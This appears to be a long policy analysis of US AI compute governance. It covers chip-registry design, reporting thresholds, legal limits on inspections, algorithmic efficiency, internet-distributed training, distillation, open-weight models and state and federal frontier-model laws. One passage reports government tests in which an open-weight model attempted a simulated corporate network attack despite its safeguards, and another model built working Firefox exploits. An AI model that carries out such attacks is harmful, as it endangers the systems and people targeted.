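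Procurement would affect more of the large chip owners, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to federal agencies. The government can easily set security terms for the chips that do its own work, but it would have more trouble imposing terms on a contractor's entire business. Several appeals courts blocked Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors because they doubted that procurement law allowed such a broad condition.

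### What a new statute would run into

Congress can almost certainly regulate AI chips under its power over interstate commerce. The harder legal questions concern inspections, secrets and how much a law can leave to the agency.

A chip registry would need inspectors who arrive at short notice, and the Fourth Amendment limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. The Court has made exceptions for closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four and refused to add hotels. Data centres probably wouldn't qualify either, at least until federal rules had governed them for some time.

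The warrant requirement is a modest obstacle because a judge can issue an inspection warrant without evidence that the owner has done anything wrong, as long as the agency chose the site under a neutral plan. Random sampling, which a registry should use anyway, is about as neutral as a plan can be. The agency can often get the warrant without warning the owner. Congress used a similar approach in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private American chemical plants with the owner's consent or a warrant. This is a useful precedent for the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which would have inspectors verify American chips as well as Chinese ones.

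Demands for records are easier to defend than searches, though *Patel* requires that a business have a chance to challenge a demand before it faces a penalty. The Supreme Court also upheld the reporting duties in the main anti-money-laundering law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting requirement could violate customers' privacy, which is a reason to ask cloud providers for less detail than they could technically provide.

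The statute itself needs to protect trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company can have a property right in secret data it gives to the government. If officials promise confidentiality and then disclose the data, the government may have to pay compensation. Existing law already makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information. The June Chip Security text applies the confidentiality section of export law to its own records. A domestic register could do the same, but Congress would still need to specify which other agencies may see the data.

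Congress also has to write laws more precisely than it once did. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress copied S.5616's "theoretical maximum" capacity without specifying a numerical precision, a judge could decide whether that meant 25,000 or 100,000 H100s, regardless of the office's preference. Congress can still give officials broad discretion if it does so explicitly. S.5616 let two officials add whatever customer questions they considered "appropriate", which is much safer than leaving them to find an inspection power in a law that doesn't mention one.

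### The 2026 bills on data centres and superintelligence

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would severely restrict domestic hardware, mostly by stopping the construction or upgrading of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, described this as a "reasonable pause". The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it, after passing laws on federal approval of AI products, the sharing of AI's economic gains, and data centres' effects on communities.

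The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one server rack. Twenty megawatts would support roughly 12,000 H100s, by the same arithmetic as the 90-day training example. The definition counts connected sites together if the same company controls them, so an owner couldn't avoid coverage by splitting a cluster between two campuses. An owner could do that under S.5616.

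The bill doesn't define "upgrading". Since its definition of a data centre includes server racks and other equipment, replacing old chips with new ones might count as upgrading. If so, the moratorium would come close to a freeze on installing AI chips. If not, owners could keep increasing their compute inside existing buildings until they ran out of electrical power. Congress should define the term before passing any similar bill.

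Even under the strict reading, a construction moratorium would limit growth but leave existing clusters running, so it wouldn't pause frontier training. Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 5 × 10^27 operations in around 100 days if all its chips worked together. Epoch AI's trend suggests that the largest runs of late 2026 will be about that size.

The bill would grant stronger investigative powers than S.5616. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. However, the bill's quarterly reports would cover matters such as water, electricity, emissions, noise and wages, and would not have to list chips or compute. The Energy Secretary could add chip counts because the required topics are only a minimum, but the reports would be public and therefore unsuitable for commercially sensitive figures.

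To keep companies from simply moving abroad, Sanders's bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at first would probably mean almost every country. The export ban wouldn't affect data centres that use Chinese chips. ControlAI wants superintelligence banned, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that a domestic data-centre ban restricts only one input while foreign developers carry on, and calls the policy "unilateral disarmament".

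In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

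*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists powers for the department that concern models, such as monitoring frontier systems, removing dangerous capabilities and destroying any superintelligence. The only hardware-related tool it names is export controls, as part of an effort to stop superintelligence abroad. It doesn't mention a chip register or checks on domestic buyers.

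That would make the pause hard to enforce. Running 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s, or fewer than three racks of Rubin chips at 8-bit precision. A little-known company with three racks could hide from a federal department much more easily than OpenAI could. Penalties of up to 20 years in prison would deter some people, but officials would still have to find the racks.

Most criticism of the bill has little to do with hardware. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the ban on "precursor" traits would cover models already in use, since one such trait is the ability to automate AI research. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, warned of lost medical and economic benefits. Neither complaint would apply to a law that only required owners of large numbers of chips to report them.

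Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI systems. Companies would do much of this work internally, before any release. Officials could learn from chip reports which companies had enough compute for it, but not whether they were doing it.

### Who should have to report

The case for closing the gap is strongest for companies that own many chips, since customer checks miss those that train on their own hardware. But every reporting duty imposes a burden, and the threshold largely determines who bears it.

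The table uses the earlier assumptions for a 16-bit training run at 40% utilisation. The last column shows how long a cluster just below each threshold would take to reach 10^26 operations.

| Threshold (H100s) | Price of the chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $544,000 | 495 years |
| 1,000 | $34 million | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | $340 million | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | $3.4 billion | 29 days |

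A threshold of 100,000 chips is too high for early warning, because an owner with slightly fewer could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take longer than the nine months that Epoch AI considers the economic limit, though training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve the time. A threshold near 10,000 seems about right for finding runs of this size, provided that the law counts all the chips under one owner's control together and also covers large renters.

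An owner of 10,000 H100s could afford to comply. If compliance required ten full-time staff at $300,000 each, the annual cost of $3 million would be less than 1% of the price of the chips. For a laboratory with 100 chips, the same staff would cost almost as much as the hardware, so universities and small companies have good reason to fear a law without a minimum size. Princeton's main AI cluster started with 300 H100s, far below the 10,000 line. When BIS proposed its own reporting rule in 2024, it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. More companies would exceed a 10,000-chip threshold today, but probably dozens rather than thousands.

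A high threshold also addresses part of the complaint that regulation favours incumbents, since the incumbents would be the ones filing reports. It doesn't address the complaint against licensing. If a new company needed permission to buy its ten-thousandth chip, established rivals could lobby against it, and even an honest review might delay the purchase by months, whereas reporting the purchase afterwards wouldn't delay it.

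The strength of the surveillance objection depends on what the government collects. An annual count of chips at each large site reveals little about anyone's private life, but cloud usage records reveal more, especially if officials can connect them to individual researchers. If the law requires only the annual count, officials will have to ask an owner how it is using its chips.

The worry about state power is harder to dismiss. A government that knows where all the large clusters are could use that information to pressure a company it dislikes, or to take over computing power in a crisis. Chip reports wouldn't create the legal authority to do either, but they would make existing or future authority easier to use. Banking rules give some reason to expect the reporting duty to expand. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has not risen since the early 1970s, while prices have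 increased roughly eightfold, so the rule now covers much smaller transactions in real terms.

The same thing could happen faster with chips. Ten thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 158 million, which 16 racks of Rubin chips already match. A company that would not have qualified as a frontier developer in 2024 might own that many racks in a few years. Congress could make the reporting duty expire unless it voted every two years to renew the threshold. The office would then have to show regularly that the reports were still worth collecting, though a deadlocked Congress could end a useful programme by accident.

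## Will control of chips still matter as AI gets more efficient?

The case for overseeing chips assumes that dangerous capabilities require many of them. That assumption is good for the first developer to reach a new capability, but much weaker for those who follow a year or two later. Chip oversight can give early warning and buy some time. How much time depends mainly on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and on whether people can get the capability without training a model themselves.

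### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less training. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run that takes *C* operations today will later take:

operations after *t* years = *C* ÷ *r*^*t*

For several years, the usual estimate was that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the underlying result, a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. If the requirement halves every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in two years.

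Newer estimates of the rate are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by Anson Ho in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The table applies these rates to a run of 10^26 operations, which takes 90 days on 32,000 H100s. The last column uses 16 H100s because MIRI's draft agreement caps undeclared clusters at that size.

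| Yearly fall in compute | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 11 |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 7.3 |
| 10× (best guess) | 10^24 | 320 | 3.3 |
| 50× (high end) | 4 × 10^22 | 13 | 1.9 |

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on a weighted average across capability levels, although Epoch AI lists the author's overall guess as 20×.

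The range is so wide because the data are poor. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date before anyone can follow a long trend. One common method fits a line through the models that reached a given score with the least training compute, and it has produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000× a year. Ho also thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including text generated by larger models. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train those larger models, and a small developer can get this part of the gain only after someone with many chips has trained them.

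### Who gains first

Efficiency gains don't help everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced 88% of the gains it estimated for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny, though, and applying the results to real models required extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

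This pattern supports the best-known reply to the efficiency worry, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown. The paper distinguishes an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given capability each year, from a "performance effect", in which everyone gets more capability from the compute they already have. If efficiency improved 10× a year, a laboratory with 320 H100s could match today's 10^26-operation run in two years. But by then a company with 32,000 H100s could achieve what takes 10^28 operations today, so it would still reach new capabilities first.

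The leading companies are behaving as if chips will still matter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and came to almost $10 billion, including infrastructure, from July to September 2026. Companies wouldn't spend like this if better algorithms were a good substitute for chips.

However, the reply is about who gets a capability first, and a model that can help someone design a pathogen is no less dangerous when the hundredth laboratory gets it. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this, and want governments to use the lead time to evaluate the largest developers' models and prepare defences before the capability spreads. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if the trend continues, regulators will have to keep lowering their thresholds, and compute-based rules will become infeasible once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically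 dangerous model.

### Compute that a pre-training count misses

The rule of six operations per parameter per token covers pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pre-training with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The model then generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 5 trillion of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 4 × 10^24, and learning takes six, which adds 3 × 10^24. A count that stopped at pre-training would miss 44% of the total.

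A law can fix this by counting all training, but total training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only the older model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern of rising training compute.

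A count of the computing used to train a model can't include what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "inference-time scaling", such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, improves its capabilities. Whoever runs the model can also run many copies. An H100 working at 10% of its peak speed on a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V3, produces about 1,350 tokens a second, enough for 27 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A hundred H100s could run 2,700 copies, and 32,000 could run more than 860,000.

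Chip counts are more reliable here because the same hardware does all of this work. A register would show that a company had 32,000 H100s whether it used them for pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. It would also cover chips used for experiments, which take most of AI developers' compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Rules that depend on fast links between chips work less well, because separate groups of chips can generate reinforcement-learning attempts and send them back over ordinary connections. S.5616 counted only machines at the same site, so it could have missed a developer that did most of this work in smaller buildings.

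### Training over the internet

Developers can also split up pre-training itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool hardware over the internet without central control. A regulator that counts linked sites together would have little difficulty with the companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites, each of them enormous.

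Community runs are far smaller. The operations in this table come from the usual six-operation rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 contributors at a time, typically with eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

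The main obstacle to training over the internet is bandwidth. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Covenant-72B* by having each contributor train alone for 20 minutes and then send a summary of its changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. The finished model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

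In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained Pluralis-8B on much weaker hardware. Each machine held only a slice of the model, and machines joined or left more than 1,200 times in 40 days. The run was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster.

Covenant-72B, the largest of the three, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, because volunteers would have to gather a huge amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. Training also gets less efficient as more machines join. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that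 training across 10,000 machines would need six times the usual compute, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 190,000 H100s instead of 32,000.

Training over the internet probably won't undermine a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations this decade, but it is already a problem for much lower limits. Covenant-72B, trained this way, used almost half of the 10^24 operations at which MIRI's draft would ban training. At the 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation that the draft assumes, a single cluster at the 16-chip cap would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. On the same assumptions, a hundred clusters of 15 H100s, each below the cap, could together reach it in about eight days, not counting delays from slow connections.

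Officials could easily find an open project because it has to recruit strangers, but a private network of a few dozen trusted groups would be harder to find. If either uses consumer GPUs, a register of data-centre chips won't include them.

### Distillation and open weights

A developer with few chips can use **distillation**, which means training a smaller or weaker model on a stronger model's answers, instead of repeating a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, or three days on a single server with eight H100s. Training R1 itself took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations. The figure for distillation leaves out the large amount of compute already used to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model.

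A distilled model loses some of the ability of the model it learned from, and smaller distilled models lose more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI judges overall that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute several times over but doesn't close it.

A White House memorandum of April 2026 similarly said that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A frontier developer can limit distillation by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk or by keeping its best model private, neither of which has much to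 do with chips.

Open-weight models are an even bigger problem for chip controls, because anyone can download one instead of training their own. How far these models lag behind the best closed ones depends on what is measured.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
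| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January, general capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model for cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 against leading US models | 8 months |

The first two rows come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used a general index of benchmark scores and compared only publicly available models. The Epoch AI rows come from *Open-weight models*. CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private tests that developers couldn't prepare for.

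For dangerous skills, the longer figures seem more relevant. British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Yet it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. In October, Epoch AI reported that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

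Once a model's weights are public, counting chips does almost nothing to stop small-scale misuse. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year. Chip oversight could still help during training, because open-weight developers also need large clusters. A US register could alert officials to Amazon's next model before its release, but not to one that Moonshot trains in China.

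### Chinese chips

American control over chips also weakens if China can make enough of its own. The most specific public estimates are from 2025, so output has probably grown since. Huawei's main AI chip that year, the Ascend 910C, could perform about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly four-fifths as many as an H100. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents, around a ninth of what Colossus 2 now holds.

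Some industry estimates were several times higher than Kessler's. In December 2025, Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, made more generous assumptions about output and still estimated Huawei's total at about 5% of Nvidia's computing power that year, falling to 2% in 2027. Huawei's chips also weren't fully Chinese. TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

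In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in compute between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but was much less sure about the longer run. China's new lithography machines could narrow the gap sooner if they work well in volume production.

A shortage of chips hasn't left Chinese models far behind, though. Epoch AI found they had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese chips are therefore a bigger threat to export controls, and to any international limit that depends on finding every chip, than to a domestic register, which would still cover the hardware in Texas.

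### Is compute a usable proxy for risk?

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether laws should use training compute at all to identify risky models. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and small new models kept outperforming large old ones. She recommended adjusting the thresholds as the field changed and combining them with other measures of risk.

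In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy but thought it the best first filter available. A regulator can measure it before anyone can test the finished model, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then other evidence to decide what the developer has to do.

The two sides are closer than they sound, since both want thresholds updated and combined with other measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) sensibly argues that compute, "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, shouldn't determine whether a risky activity goes ahead. That advice is consistent with a duty to report but not with a ban above a fixed number of operations.

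Work from 2025 and 2026 has strengthened both cases. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress at the frontier came mainly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared algorithmic improvements added a factor of only 7.5. This supports Heim and Koessler, because it means the most capable new models will usually come from some of the largest training runs. But the paper also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. An efficient developer could therefore be far below a threshold and still match a wasteful one above it, which supports Hooker.

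A proxy written into law can also fail completely. LawAI, a legal research group, cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress built around digital tape recorders. The act's definition of a digital recording left out computer hard drives, so a court held that it didn't cover an early MP3 player. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports thresholds but, for this reason, calls for regulators to have the power to revise them quickly.

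But revising a threshold quickly doesn't help unless the law specifies what the threshold is meant to track. A 10^26 threshold should rise about fivefold a year to keep identifying the frontier, but fall about tenfold a year, on Ho's best guess, to keep identifying a fixed dangerous capability. After two years, the first threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27 operations and the second 10^24, a 2,500-fold difference. The higher one would apply to a few companies that can easily afford to comply, and the lower one to anyone who can run 320 H100s for three months.

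## What can rules on chips do that rules on models cannot, and the reverse?

Rules on chips can reveal a large developer that hasn't announced itself, but they can't show whether its model is dangerous. Rules on models can make a developer look for dangerous abilities and fix weak safeguards, but they mostly depend on the developer coming forward. S.5616 combined the two, but most later laws and bills on frontier development inside the United States have dealt with models alone.

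### The model rules so far

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

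New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also notes that California makes developers publish information about their models, while the EU makes them give it to regulators.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier AI. It has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one before.

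| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, large developers | The same, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| RAISE | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
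| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of smaller ones the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER, all developers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER, large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit |
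| FRONTIER, very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

The U.S. House of Representatives text lets officials raise these thresholds but not lower them. Officials could therefore keep pace as frontier training runs grow, but couldn't cover smaller runs once those were enough to reproduce a dangerous ability.

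None of these laws puts a duty on chip sellers or cloud providers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered compute providers as well as developers and required developers to be able to shut a model down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS observes that the bills that later became law were closer to what the industry already did.

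Another approach is to regulate the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, with spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities, and some risks come from the company as a whole, such as poor security or careless use of unreleased models. A spending test would miss a small company that cheaply developed a model with a dangerous ability. The FRONTIER Act uses part of the idea, since its upper tiers depend on revenue and spending, but a company enters any tier only after starting a run of more than 10^26 operations.

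### Comparing the two kinds of rule

| | Rules on chips | Rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can observe | Who has how many chips, and where | What a model can do, and how well its safeguards work |
| When the rule acts | At purchase, installation or rental | Mostly at release or after an incident |
| Who is regulated | Chip sellers, cloud providers, data-centre owners | Model developers |
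| What evades it | Downloaded or distilled models; small or foreign clusters | Undeclared training; models below the threshold; foreign developers |
| False positives | Big chip users that train no frontier model | Big models that turn out to be harmless |
| Main costs | Record-keeping and inspections | Testing, audits and delayed releases |
| Harms it fits | Harms that take many chips | Harms from a particular ability or a failed safeguard |

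Chip records can miss differences in risk between AI products. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations with fewer safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. The records of the chips that trained it would therefore be identical, although the two products pose very different risks of cyberattack. Rules on models can treat the products differently, but much of the evidence comes from the developer. SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks and doesn't require an outside audit.

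Chip rules have a clear advantage in timing because a company has to order and install its hardware, which usually takes months, before it can train anything. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require the report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release, so a developer could wait until release day to publish it. Large developers do have some earlier duties. Under SB 53, they send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

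Chip rules also apply to people other than the developer. A cloud provider has less reason to hide a customer's training run than the customer does. The drawback is that chip rules involve more companies, including many with no interest in frontier AI, whereas only a handful would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

The best argument for having both kinds of rule is that they have different loopholes. A developer that doesn't tell the model regulator about a huge training run still has to get the chips from someone. A person who downloads a finished model needs few chips, but the developer that released it may have had duties under a model rule. Neither kind of American rule does much about an open-weight model that a Chinese company trains in China on chips it already has.

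The harm from a false positive depends more on how the government responds than on whether the rule covers chips or models. A film studio with 10,000 chips that has to report a yearly count only has some extra paperwork to do. But if officials wrongly decide that a model is dangerous and have it withdrawn, every customer loses it. Requiring a licence to buy chips could do similar damage.

The two kinds of rules also impose different burdens. Reporting would be a minor expense for the owner of 10,000 H100s. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would pay for an outside assessment at least every six months, which they could also afford. Delay may hurt them more. In December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one on a general index, so a 30-day wait before release would use up about a third of that lead.

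Chip rules fit harms that depend on scale, such as those that could arise when one company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of a capable model. They also fit the period when only a few companies can afford to train a model with some new ability. Model rules fit harms that one user could cause with one copy.

### An unknown company with 30,000 chips

Suppose an unknown company buys 30,000 H100s for about $1 billion and installs them in California. It trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, which takes about 96 days at 40% utilisation. It uses the model for its own research and never releases it.

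The model rules would require very little:

- **SB 53.** The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. With no release it owes no transparency report, and with no revenue it owes no safety framework. If it lost control of the model, it would have to report this only if someone died or was injured.
- **RAISE.** The company has no revenue, so it is below the threshold.
- **EU AI Act.** The duties apply to models that a provider puts on the European market, and this one isn't there.
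- **FRONTIER Act.** The company would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. Its chips alone would meet the $1 billion spending test, because the bill counts capital spending. But it would also need $50 million in revenue to count as large, so it wouldn't have to register.

A rule based only on spending would cover this company, though officials would still have to find out that it existed. The rule would miss a company that rented the same chips, because renting them for 96 days would cost only around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

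A chip rule with a threshold of 10,000 H100s would work much better than a rule on models. The owner would have to report the chips when it installed them, and if it didn't, the seller's records would show a $1 billion order from an unfamiliar buyer. If the company rented the chips instead, the cloud provider would have a bill for 69 million chip-hours. Before the training run was over, officials could ask the company what it was doing.

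If the office asked a company what its chips were for, the company might answer that it designs drugs, and chip records couldn't prove otherwise. Even if the company admitted training a general-purpose model, the chip rule wouldn't let the office make it test that model for dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act includes a power to restrict even a model's internal use, but officials can't use that power until they know about the model.

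The office might also have to move fast. With 30,000 Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, the same run would take five and a half days. If companies reported only at the start of training, the office would have almost no time to respond, so they have to report when they buy or install the chips.

### A known developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a well-known developer releases a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Its 100 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 100 gigabytes, so the model fits on two H100s.

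Chip records would show that the developer had a large cluster, which everyone already knew, but they wouldn't distinguish this model from its harmless predecessor. After the release, anyone with the weights and two H100s could run a copy. Even MIRI's draft agreement would allow undeclared groups of up to 16 H100s, enough to run eight copies.

Model rules have a better chance here, provided the developer finds the ability in time. SB 53 would require a large developer to assess the model under its own framework, publish a summary and follow the framework, so it would forbid the release only if the framework did. The EU would require the developer to reduce the risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside body that found an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could order the developer to stop.

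Such an order works well if customers use the model over the internet, because the developer can switch it off. It does little if the developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The FRONTIER Act's orders also bind people who knowingly act with the developer, but that wouldn't include a stranger who had downloaded a copy.

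The government would therefore have to act before release, which raises the constitutional problem of prior restraint. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

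If the developer had trained the model with less than 10^26 operations, SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply at all, though the EU could still designate it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

### June 2026: a law for goods applied to models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to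 an AI model rather than to chips.

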